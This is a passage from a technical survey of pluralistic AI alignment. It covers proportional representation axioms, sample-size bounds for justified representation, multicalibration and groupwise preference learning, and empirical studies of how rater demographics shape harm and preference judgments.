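| D | 30% | 64% | 23% |

In the first case, all 30 members of D prefer each of D's six responses to a1. Each of these responses therefore has a limit of 0.30, though only 5 percent of people rank it first. The policy in effect counts D's members six times. PPA allows this because it sets only a minimum for each response, and M's 16 percent is exactly the minimum for a1. A scattered minority can therefore do very well without any label or agreement on a favorite, while a cohesive majority gets less than its share. In the second case, each of D's responses has a limit of 0.05, and D gets slightly less than its share. In both cases, D's members still receive random responses, since the system doesn't know who is asking. A member of D gets the response from their own cluster 11 percent of the time in the first case and 4 percent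 in the second.

Kim and colleagues also prove that PPA conflicts with always choosing a response that beats every other by majority vote. They therefore add a setting that shifts probability toward responses with high limits. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the basic policy beat a random movie in 60 percent of comparisons, and its lowest ratio of probability to group share was 0.49. RLHF won 78 percent, but its lowest ratio was zero because it gave some people's favorites no probability. With the setting high enough, the new method matched RLHF on both measures.

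The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is the chance that a person prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Task | Win rate, basic PPA policy | Win rate, DPO | Lowest ratio, basic PPA policy | Lowest ratio, DPO |
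|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten colors | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Answers for schoolchildren or PhD students | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

These results are much weaker than those for movies. Choosing colors uniformly at random, which requires no training, guarantees a ratio of at least 0.10, and the trained model's ratio was lower. In the other two tasks, 80 percent of the simulated people belonged to one group and 20 percent to the other, and exact proportionality would have given a ratio of 1. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and classified the responses, which adds noise. Kim and colleagues call the findings initial evidence.

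### Choosing a few rankings to stand for many

If people provide full rankings, developers can ask for more than matching pairs. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to replace *n* rankings with *k* equally weighted ones, where each output ranking could guide one reward function. They define three properties, each of which must hold for every whole number *t* from 1 to *k*:

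- Pairwise proportionality: if at least *tn*/*k* people prefer one response to another, at least *t* output rankings do too.
- Positional proportionality: if at least *tn*/*k* people place a response in their top ℓ, at least *t* output rankings do too, for every ℓ.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC): if at least *tn*/*k* people rank the same set of responses above all others, in any order, at least *t* output rankings do too.

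Either of the last two properties would have protected the people who want b. With four output rankings the quota is a quarter, and a third of people put b first, so at least one output ranking must put b first. The rankings abc, cba, bac and cab satisfy all three properties in that example.

Positional proportionality and PSC can each be achieved for any set of rankings and any *k*, and the team gives polynomial-time algorithms for both. For PSC, they treat a ranking as a path that starts from the empty set and adds one response at a time. Each person sends *k*/*n* units of flow along their path, so a set that *tn*/*k* people rank on top receives at least *t* units. The team then uses a standard theorem about networks to turn this fractional flow into *k* whole paths, at least *t* of which pass through any such set.

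Pairwise proportionality, the closest of the three to pairwise calibration, isn't always possible. For any *k* of at least 2 and any *n* of at least *k* + 2, the team constructs rankings for which it fails. This is consistent with the theorem about small ensembles, which limits the average error but allows larger errors on some pairs. Failures may be rare in practice. The counterexample for four people and two output rankings uses 24 responses, and an exhaustive search found none with seven or fewer. All three properties can hold together if the preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses can be ordered along a line, such as from short to long, and each person likes a response less the farther it is from their favorite point.

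It is always possible to satisfy a relaxed version of pairwise proportionality in which a response needs to win only half as many output rankings as its support would justify. Discouragingly, developers can do this without consulting anyone, by combining any ranking with its reverse in equal numbers, as in the pair abc and cba.

PSC can give D a place that approval ballots don't. If all 30 members rank d1 to d6 above everything else and there are five output rankings, the quota is 20, so at least one output ranking must put those six responses on top. But only one of the six can come first, so a policy trained on that ranking serves one cluster's favorite. D also loses its guaranteed place if 11 members put b among their top six, because the other 19 fall short of the quota.

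Meeting these guarantees may require output rankings that nobody holds. The team gives an example with four people and six responses in which no two of the four original rankings satisfy any of the three properties. Developers who pick real or simulated people to represent a population may therefore be unable to meet the guarantees, even with complete information. Such information is scarce because most annotators compare only a few pairs. The team leaves open how to work from partial rankings and how to turn the output rankings into reward functions that a model can learn.

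## How much data each guarantee needs

Developers rarely know what everyone covered by a guarantee wants, so they survey a sample of people and rely on it to resemble the population. How many people they need depends on the guarantee and, above all, on how small a group it has to protect.

For justified representation, a sample is one randomly chosen person's full approval ballot on a single prompt, with a yes or no for every candidate response. For multicalibration, a sample is one labeled comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and the person's recorded traits and choice. A ballot on 100 responses takes 100 judgments, all on the same prompt, while comparisons can come from many prompts and together train one predictor for all of them.

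### Sampling ballots

In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Gregory Kehne studies how many ballots developers need to find a slate that satisfies an axiom for the whole population with high probability. For a slate of size *k*, JR guarantees a place to cohesive groups with a share of at least 1/*k*, but some slate always serves every cohesive group with a share above 1/(*k* + 1). The gap between these shares leaves room for sampling error. It is 3.3 percentage points for a slate of five and 0.24 points for a slate of 20. In general the gap is about 1/*k*², and estimating a share to within ε takes about 1/ε² ballots, so the number of ballots needed can include powers as high as *k*⁴.

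One rule is to pick the slate with the highest coverage in the sample, meaning the largest share of people who approve at least one response on it. To see why this works, suppose a slate violates JR. Then at least 1/*k* of the population approves some omitted response but nothing on the slate. Coverage is therefore at most 1 − 1/*k*, so at least one of the *k* selected responses is the only one approved by no more than 1/*k* − 1/*k*² of the population. Replacing that response with the omitted one would raise coverage by at least 1/*k*². Any slate whose coverage is less than 1/*k*² below the best possible therefore satisfies JR.

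The developers have to estimate the coverage of every possible slate this accurately. If there are *m* responses and the acceptable probability of failure is δ, the constants in Kehne's proof give a sufficient number of ballots of

$$2k^4\left(\ln\binom{m}{k} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For a slate of five from the 11 responses in our example, with δ at 5 percent, that is about 11,400 ballots. For a slate of 20 from 100 responses, it is about 16 million. The logarithm of the number of slates grows roughly as *k* log *m*, so the total grows as *k*⁵ log *m*.

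Kehne's main result reduces this to about *k*⁴ log *m* and covers the stronger axiom EJR+. A slate satisfies EJR+ if no swap of one response for another raises its average score under proportional approval voting by about 1/*k*² or more. The developers first choose a slate using a sample too small to measure gains this precisely. They then draw new ballots and look for improvements that swap about *k*^(1/4) responses at once, then *k*^(1/8), and so on down to one or two. There are many possible large swaps, but rough estimates are enough at that stage because only large gains matter. Small swaps need precise estimates, but there are few of them to check. Each stage needs about *k*⁴ ballots.

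The saving is theoretical so far, because the new bound also contains the ninth power of log *k*. For a slate of 20, that term is about 19,000, far larger than the factor of 20 that the method saves.

### When too few ballots cause failure

Kehne proves that some elections need about *k*³ ballots, using an example with one more bloc than the *k* places on the slate. With 20 places, one bloc has 5 percent of the population and 20 others have 4.75 percent each, and every bloc approves only its own response. The slate has to leave out one bloc, and it fails JR only if that is the 5 percent bloc. The best rule drops the response with the fewest supporters in the sample. To avoid dropping the 5 percent bloc's response, the developers have to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points between shares of about 5 percent, which takes on the order of 0.05/0.0025² = 8,000 ballots, or 20³.

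The lower bound holds only if the developers require a very small probability of failure, of order 1/*k*². In this election, dropping a bloc at random satisfies JR 95 percent of the time without any ballots. Kehne sees no strong reason to think either *k*³ or *k*⁴ is the true rate.

The number of ballots also has to grow with the number of candidate responses, *m*, but slowly. Going from 100 responses to a million triples log *m*. Having people judge a million responses is the greater burden.

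No fixed number of ballots is enough for the version of JR that uses the smaller Droop quota, because it leaves no margin for sampling error. Suppose 26 people form one bloc of six and four blocs of five, with four places to fill. Only the bloc of six exceeds the Droop quota of 5.2. If the developers ask 25 people and miss one from that bloc, all five blocs appear equally large. As the population grows, the qualifying bloc's lead can become an arbitrarily small share of it.

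Counting is enough to check a finished slate when every ballot is available, but no fixed sample size is enough, even at the usual quota, because the unserved supporters of an omitted response may barely reach the quota or barely miss it. The *k*³ bound and the impossibility for Droop quotas also hold when people rank candidates and the slate must satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions.

Developers need far fewer ballots if they protect only groups that exceed the quota by a fixed percentage, which lowers Kehne's bound to about *k*² log *m*. The simple coverage rule also needs less data. For a slate of 20 from 100 responses, raising the minimum protected group size from 5 to 6 percent cuts the number of ballots needed from 16 million to about 600,000.

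About *k*² ballots are also enough for JR when a fixed share of the population supports the same response, as 45 percent support a1 in our example, or when some slate serves nearly everyone. An election can need more than about *k*³ ballots only if some slate divides nearly the whole population into *k* almost equal blocs with little overlap. Kehne expects this to be rare in practice.

Tests on real ballots support that expectation. Kehne took five participatory budgeting elections from Warsaw and Amsterdam, chosen because they looked difficult, and ignored project costs. For each election he drew 500 samples at every size from 10 to 250 ballots, and checked whether the resulting slates satisfied JR and EJR+ for all the voters. The proportional rules succeeded with far fewer ballots than the worst-case bounds. One Warsaw election had 12 places and 53 projects, so *k*³ is 1,728 and *k*⁴ is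 20,736, both well above the largest sample of 250. Picking the slate with the best coverage, which guarantees only JR, did surprisingly badly on EJR+. Kehne adds that even these elections may not have been hard enough to distinguish between the good rules.

### Ballots with most answers missing

Few people will judge hundreds of responses. On Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's comments, participants in a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing submitted 197 comments and each voted on about 11. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies how to satisfy the axioms when each person judges only a few candidates.

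Choosing in advance which comments each person sees doesn't work well. Suppose half the population approves only comment 1, the other half approves both 2 and 3, and there are two places to fill. JR requires comment 1, but all three comments have 50 percent support. To tell comment 1 from the other two, the developers have to ask the same people about at least two of the three. If the three are among 197 comments and each person sees two, the developers have to cover a large share of the 19,306 possible pairs. In larger examples, even asking about pairs doesn't distinguish the comments. A computer search found cases in which a fixed plan needs on the order of *m*¹¹ queries, where *m* is the number of comments. For 197 comments, *m*¹¹ is about 10²⁵.

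The number of people needed becomes manageable if developers adapt their questions to earlier votes. In Halpern and colleagues' method, developers keep a provisional slate of *k* comments and show each new participant that slate plus a few other comments. They then make the swap that appears to raise the proportional approval score most, and repeat. Each swap has to raise the score by about 1/*k*², so there are roughly *k*² swaps, and measuring gains that small takes about *k*⁴ people for each batch of comments. With *m* comments in all, the total is about *m* × *k*⁶ people, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, or three million for 197 comments and five places. If developers protect only groups that exceed the quota by a fixed percentage, the exponent falls from six to three and the total to about 25,000.

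The team tested a version designed to need less data, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often. The data came from 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants each, and each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. Across slates of five, seven and ten comments, the method met a condition that ensures EJR in 83 percent of runs. In the other runs, it still protected any group at least a third larger than EJR requires. Choosing the most-approved comments failed the condition in 38 percent of runs, even with access to every vote.

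These figures partly depend on predicted votes, because most votes were missing and the team filled them in with a statistical model before simulating the discussions. The team also removed comments that more than 60 percent of participants approved, because these made the axioms too easy to satisfy.

### Comparisons for multicalibration

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the number of comparisons grows as developers demand more accuracy. It measures a predictor's error on a group by adding up the errors at each predicted value *v*, and requires

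$$\max_{g \in G}\ \sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{x \in g,\ f(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for members of the group who receive the prediction *v*, and 0 for everyone else. Each error is therefore weighted by the share of the population it affects. If predictions are off by 0.1 throughout a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, the weighted error is 0.005.

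Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻² samples, since developers can estimate the population's average and predict it for everyone. Multicalibration needs about ε⁻³, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.005, that is about 40,000 samples for plain calibration and 8 million for multicalibration.

The proof that ε⁻³ samples are necessary places roughly 1/ε equally common kinds of people along a line. The probability of choosing the first response rises along the line in steps, but each step is slightly above or below its regular height, by an amount of order ε. Because the probability rises, any prediction is too low for everyone beyond some point on the line and too high for everyone before it. The paper constructs a small family of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every such division of the line. A predictor that is calibrated on these groups must therefore be accurate almost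 everywhere, so its predictions must show whether each step is above or below its regular height. Learning this takes about 1/ε² samples for each of the roughly 1/ε steps, or about ε⁻³ in total.

An existing algorithm nearly matches this rate. It divides predictions into *B* bands and processes *T* samples one at a time. Rounding to a band adds an error of about 1/*B*, and chance variation adds about √(*B*/*T*). These errors are equal when *B* is the cube root of *T*, so an error of 0.005 requires 200 bands and 8 million samples, or 40,000 per band. The final predictor chooses at random among the prediction rules from all the rounds. For the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the known guarantee corresponds to ε⁻⁷ samples on the same measure, or about 10¹⁶ for an error of 0.005.

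The cubic rate applies when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. If the number is fixed, ε⁻² is enough, because the groups divide the population into at most 2^|*G*| cells and the developers can estimate the average in each. But the constant can be large. At ε = 0.005, eight groups can create 256 cells, in which case this method needs more data than the cubic rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

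Predicting more about a group takes many more samples. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) consider predictors that report several quantities together. Predicting an average rating and the typical distance from it takes about ε⁻⁴ samples, or 1.6 billion at ε = 0.005. Predicting the average, variance and skewness takes about ε⁻⁵. In both cases, the number of groups adds only a separate term of about ε⁻² log |*G*|.

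### Comparisons for groupwise learning

GLHF, which limits how badly a policy can lose to a fixed rival within each listed group, has a bound with explicit constants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that after *T* comparisons, with probability 1 − δ, the exploitability of every group is at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{Tp}} + \frac{8RH}{Tp},$$

where *p* is the group's mass. If the policy may use any lottery over *m* responses and starts from equal probabilities, then for *K* groups

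$$H = \ln m + \ln\!\Big[K\big(1+\tfrac12\ln(T+1)\big)\Big] + \ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

*R* is *m* − 1 if the developers choose pairs by active sampling and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 if they choose them at random. With ten responses, these values are 9 and 45, so active sampling needs about a fifth as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

For a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, with 1,000 groups on the list, four responses and δ of 0.05, the bound after a million active comparisons is 0.29. A rival could therefore still win about 65 percent of comparisons within the group. If the members all value one response at 1 and β is 4, their guaranteed welfare is about 0.70. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 8.3 million comparisons.

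Actual performance can be much better than the bound guarantees. In the coffee study, GLHF outperformed NLHF after training on only about 3,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the bound is about 0.85 for the whole population and exceeds 1 for a group that makes up a fifth of it. Exploitability can never exceed 1, so the bound for that group guarantees nothing.

### What a group of 5 percent requires

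A group of exactly 5 percent meets the quota on a slate of 20. The next table compares the data requirement for that slate with the requirements for the same group under the other two guarantees.

| Guarantee | One sample | Samples needed | Constants and logarithms | If the group is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JR with 20 places | A full ballot on one prompt | 8,000 to 160,000 | Left out | 8 to 16 times as many |
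| Multicalibration with an error of 0.1 within the group | One comparison with traits | 8 million | Left out | 8 times as many |
| GLHF with an exploitability of at most 0.29 | One comparison with group memberships | 1 million | Included | About twice as many |

The totals aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. A slate's guarantee applies to a single prompt, whereas a multicalibrated predictor's guarantee holds on average across all prompts. The GLHF figure is for one prompt with four responses. The totals also depend heavily on constants. For example, the simple coverage rule raises the JR figure to 16 million ballots when there are 100 responses.

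The figure for multicalibration also comes from a simple conversion of the population-wide measure, and nobody has shown that it is tight for a single small group. If the hard staircase lay entirely within the group, the same calculation would give about 0.1⁻³ = 1,000 members, or 20,000 people in all. The true requirement could be anywhere from 20,000 to 8 million people, before constants and logarithms.

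The last column is easier to compare. Under JR, a smaller quota means fewer sampled members per group and a longer slate, which leaves less room for error. GLHF lets developers set the acceptable error separately, so they need extra data only to make up for the smaller number of sampled members.

### Long lists and small groups

Adding groups to a list requires little extra data. Combinations of 20 yes-or-no traits define 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 22, compared with 7 for a list of 1,000. In the GLHF example, listing a million groups instead of 1,000 would raise the bound for the 5 percent group from 0.29 to 0.38, and listing all 3.5 billion would raise it to 0.47. Keeping the list at 1,000 but shrinking the group to 2 percent would also raise the bound to 0.47.

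Combining traits quickly produces small groups. If five traits are independent and each divides the population in half, people with a given combination of all five make up 1/32 of the population. With ten traits, the share is 1/1,024. Getting the same bound for a group of that size takes about 1,024 times as many comparisons as getting it for the whole population. Rare traits shrink groups faster. If three independent traits each describe a tenth of people, one person in a thousand has all three.

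Developers can serve an intersectional minority better by listing many combinations of traits, but they also need to recruit enough people who have those traits. Computation also limits the list. If developers listed all 3.5 billion groups, each person would belong to about a million of them, and GLHF would have to update all of that person's groups after each comparison.

### How many people to simulate

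In the system that Kraiczy and colleagues study, developers simulate a sample of people and choose a slate from the simulated responses. Here one sample is a whole simulated person. If a slate satisfies reward PJR+, which extends proportional representation to graded preferences, for the simulated people, it approximately satisfies it for a population of $n_H$ people with probability 1 − δ, provided the sample size is

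$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k\,n_H}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

This theorem assumes that each simulation exactly matches the person's preferences. The tolerance ε adds to the share of the population that a group needs to be sure of one place. With ten places and ε = 0.03, that share rises from 10 percent to 13 percent.

For eight billion people, ten places and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 15,997 simulations at ε = 0.03. The paper gives roughly 9,000, but that corresponds to ε = 0.04, where the formula gives 8,999. Population size matters little. For 330 million people, the number at ε = 0.03 falls only to about 14,200. The team also proves a bound that depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe preferences but not on population size.

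Adding three percentage points to the required bloc size matters more on a longer slate. With 20 places, the requirement rises from 5 percent to 8 percent, so a bloc of 5 percent loses its guarantee. Lowering the requirement to 6 percent takes about 147,000 simulations.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee for groups that qualify. If all of a group's members lie within an angle β of an omitted response, the theorem guarantees the best-served member a response within 4β instead of β. When β is 10 degrees, the guaranteed reward falls from 0.98 to 0.77, even with perfect simulations.

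### Separate reward models for small groups

Developers who know which group each person belongs to could also fit a separate reward model to each group's judgments. MaxMin-RLHF does this, then trains the policy to raise the reward of whichever group's reward is lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested MaxMin-RLHF on movie reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred short ones. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, and its results came close to the majority's only when its share was about 20 percent.

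When a reward model is fitted separately to one group, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments from that group. For a minority with 5 percent of the data, the error is therefore about 4.5 times as large as it would be with as many judgments as the whole dataset contains.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a common set of features from everyone's judgments and separate weights on those features for each group. They compared this shared model with separate models on reviews and on solutions to school mathematics problems. In this review task, which differed from the earlier one, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. In mathematics, the majority mainly wanted short solutions, while the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on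 the true rewards scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

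Shared features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied at least 15 percent of the data. Their score was lower at 5 percent than at 1 percent, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

The theory behind the shared model gives every group an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset. That bound can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because developers still have to learn each group's weights from its own judgments. The method also relies on the groups having something in common. Both simulated minorities partly shared the majority's tastes, or at least judged responses by related qualities. A minority whose preferences depend on features that nobody else cares about would gain much less from other people's data.

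## How far real groups agree and how much traits reveal

Proportional axioms help minorities whose members agree, and multigroup guarantees help minorities that recorded traits can identify. Only studies of real people can show how common each kind is. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rate whether text or images are harmful. These studies have unusually detailed records of who gave each rating, but they collect harm ratings rather than choices between responses.

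### Measuring agreement within a group

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, introduced the group association index to test whether people who share a trait judge things alike:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement among members of the group}}{\text{agreement between members and everyone else}}$$

A value of 1 means that members agree with one another about as much as with outsiders. A higher value means that the group has, to some degree, a view of its own, and a lower value means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another.

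Krippendorff's alpha is one measure of agreement. It equals 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*, where *Dₒ* is how often two people disagree about the same item and *Dₑ* is how often they would disagree by chance, given how common each rating is. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The measure of agreement with outsiders works the same way, but each pair has one group member and one outsider. To test significance, the team shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counts how often a random group gets a result as extreme. Because testing dozens of groups will produce some false positives, the team also reports which results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

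Justified representation depends on agreement within the group, which the index alone doesn't measure. If agreement is 0.05 inside a group and 0.02 with outsiders, the index is their ratio, 2.5, though the members barely agree on anything. The index can also fail for a minority that opposes the majority, as group D does. If approval of each of the 11 responses counts as a rating, agreement within D is 0.05 and agreement with outsiders is −0.16, which is worse than chance. In the variant where all 30 members approve d, the figures are 1 and −0.33. Both ratios are negative and therefore meaningless, but agreement within D clearly distinguishes the scattered minority from the bloc.

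### Young Black raters in DIVE

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, created the DIVE dataset to compare combinations of traits. They recruited 23 to 25 people in the United States or the United Kingdom for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and kept 637 people in total after quality checks. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, together with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. The table shows the groups most relevant here. Its rater numbers are estimates that assume all 30 combinations are the same size.

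| Group | Raters (estimate) | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gen Z (18 to 27) | 210 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 | No |
| All women | 320 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 | Before correction only |
| All Black raters | 130 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Black Gen Z | 40 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Black Millennials (28 to 43) | 40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 | Yes |
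| Black Gen X (44 and over) | 40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 | No |
| South Asian women | 65 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.15 | Before correction only |
| East Asian Gen X | 40 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 | No |
| Latinx Gen X | 40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 | No |

The paper's text gives 1.03 for all of Gen Z. Young people as a whole have no distinct view of harm, but young Black people do, and they agree with one another more than Black raters in general do. Rastogi and colleagues report 41 index values for single traits and pairs of traits, of which 12 are significant before correction. Only those for Black raters, Black Gen Z and Black Millennials remain significant after it. The result for South Asian women is therefore suggestive at best, and no combination of age and gender stands out.

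This pattern favors the proportional axioms, which can respond to agreement among young Black people without anyone listing them as a group. A developer who listed only "young" and "Black" would miss part of that agreement. But the group also has to meet the quota. Each combination of age and ethnicity makes up about a fifteenth of DIVE's raters, so even a unanimous group would need a slate of about 15 places unless outsiders approved the same response. Because DIVE's pool is split evenly across these combinations, it doesn't show the group's share of a real population.

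Young Black raters are also not close to unanimous overall. If two ratings are equally common, their alpha of 0.33 could mean that they split about 79 to 21 on every image, compared with about 75 to 25 for the whole pool, whose alpha is 0.24. It could also mean that they are unanimous on a third of the images and agree no more than they would by chance on the rest. They would then be a bloc on some prompts and scattered on others, and an axiom that works prompt by prompt would protect them only where they are a bloc.

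The DIVE data can't show which is closer to the truth. DIVE has 31,980 responses, roughly one per image from each of the 30 combinations, so the figure for Black Gen Z rests on about two people per image, typically a man and a woman. Young Black women make up a single combination, so agreement among them is almost impossible to measure with this design. Rastogi and colleagues describe groups defined by three traits as more cohesive than broader ones, but they report index values only for groups defined by at most two.

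Older East Asian and older Latinx raters, the groups at the bottom of the table, each agreed less among themselves than with everyone else. Neither index is statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, a slate would do little for them as groups.

How distinct a group looks also depends on the subject. Of 450 images chosen for possible bias, simulated five-person panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. Splitting raters by age made little difference for violent or sexually explicit images.

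These results concern what people find harmful, which is closer to a veto than to an approval. Two people who both call an image harmful may want entirely different replacements, as D's members do, and people who agree that a response is harmless may still disagree about whether it is good. DIVE therefore shows that some intersections share objections, but not whether they would approve a common response. The images were also unusually contentious, because the team favored those on which earlier safety raters had split.

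### Earlier evidence from DICES

Before DIVE, much of the evidence came from DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed how 252 raters in the United States and India judged 1,340 of these conversations. In one, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Thirty-six percent of 25 White raters and 70 percent of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, so almost a third of the Black raters did not.

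Across all the conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself once the team held other traits constant, but the two together did, which is the pattern of an intersectional minority. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe.

The effects improved the model's predictions but explained little. The model's fixed effects accounted for 28.1 percent of the variance without combinations of traits and 29.7 percent with them. Most of that may not be demographic, because both figures include the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences in ratings. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation already explained 58.8 percent, and adding every trait and combination raised this to 60.4 percent. Some combinations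 also had very few raters, as there were only 24 East Asian raters across all genders and ten Indigenous raters.

### How little traits explain

More recent measurements point the same way, though they are shares of different totals. In Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings. Allowing the traits to interact tripled this to 6.9 percent, while features of the requests explained 27.3 percent. I would not rely on that increase as a reason to list intersections of traits, because the model uses 24 predictors to describe 100 people.

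Even 24 arbitrary predictors, fitted freely, would account for about 24 percent of the differences among 100 people's average ratings. The model also has no separate term for each rater, so it counts one person's 150 ratings as 150 pieces of evidence about that person's traits.

That omission can matter a great deal. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined datasets of hateful and offensive comments using models that include a term for each rater. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no trait had a clear effect by itself. They suggest that an earlier analysis of the smaller dataset found such effects because it lacked this term. Across their analyses, some combinations of traits and some pairings of a trait with a feature of the text did matter. For example, hateful words influenced older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. The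 patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a combination that matters in one may not belong on the list for another. Their method also pushes small, uncertain effects toward zero, so an effect that seems absent may only be weak.

Two studies of social media posts give similar magnitudes. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels, which leaves 8 percent for demographics and random error together. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports associations, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.17 between raters' ideology and their use of the label "hate speech", and 0.07 between party and the label "conspiracy". If each label is a yes-or-no choice, squaring these figures gives the variance explained, about 3 percent and 0.5 percent.

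The evidence closest to reward modeling comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. For 1,394 of these people, *PEBS* estimates an offset (how generous their scores are) and a slope (how much their scores change with the reward model's). It then tests whether either is related to age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English. Only the link between gender and the offset remains significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explains just 1.8 percent of the variance in the offset. Yet adjusting for each individual lowered prediction error by 8.6 percent compared with one adjustment for everyone, so people differ in ways that these traits don't capture.

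However, most of that gain came from the offsets, and a generous rater may prefer the same responses as a strict one. The PRISM result is therefore better evidence of how people use a scale than of what they want. The analysis also reports no test of combined traits, so it doesn't cover intersectional minorities.

### When traits act as a name tag

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater's traits or individual identity better predicts their ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of prediction head used in reward models, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received each rater's age, gender, race and education, some received an identification number for each rater, and others received both or neither.

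For people in the training data, traits improved predictions a little, and each rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID number gained nothing further. For people the model hadn't seen, traits made almost no difference. When the team compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters whose combination was common, they found that the gains went mainly to those with a unique combination. Such a combination identifies a single person, so the model had learned how particular people rate and little about people like them.

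Developers who list thousands of intersections may end up with cells that contain only one rater. Correcting the predictions for such a cell fits them to that person, and the next person with the same traits may want something else. A hundred judgments from one member can't substitute for judgments from a hundred members, even if the total number of comparisons is the same.

The result is limited because all the raters were in the United States and the team used only four traits. A model's failure to learn a pattern also doesn't prove that none exists. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study in which traits predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did.

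Ignoring a trait can also cause large errors for a small group even when the trait explains little of the variance in choices. Suppose 80 percent of a group prefer response *r*, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, and the group makes up 5 percent of the population. Membership then explains only 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3² / 0.25, or 1.7 percent, of the variance in choices. A model that ignores membership still underestimates the share of the group that prefers *r* by almost 30 percentage points. Multicalibration is meant to prevent this kind of error, so the small percentages above are not a reason to dismiss it.

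### Training on one group's feedback

Differences between groups can also carry through to a trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. (Percentages from this type of regression normally describe odds, and not points on the scale.)

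Agreement within groups was also modest here. For toxicity, alpha was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White raters and 0.33 among conservatives. The paper doesn't report agreement across groups, so an association index can't be calculated from these figures.

The team then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' feedback instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. These differences are statistically reliable but smaller than the effect of how developers handle disagreement among raters. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while keeping only the majority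 verdict reduced it by 0.158.

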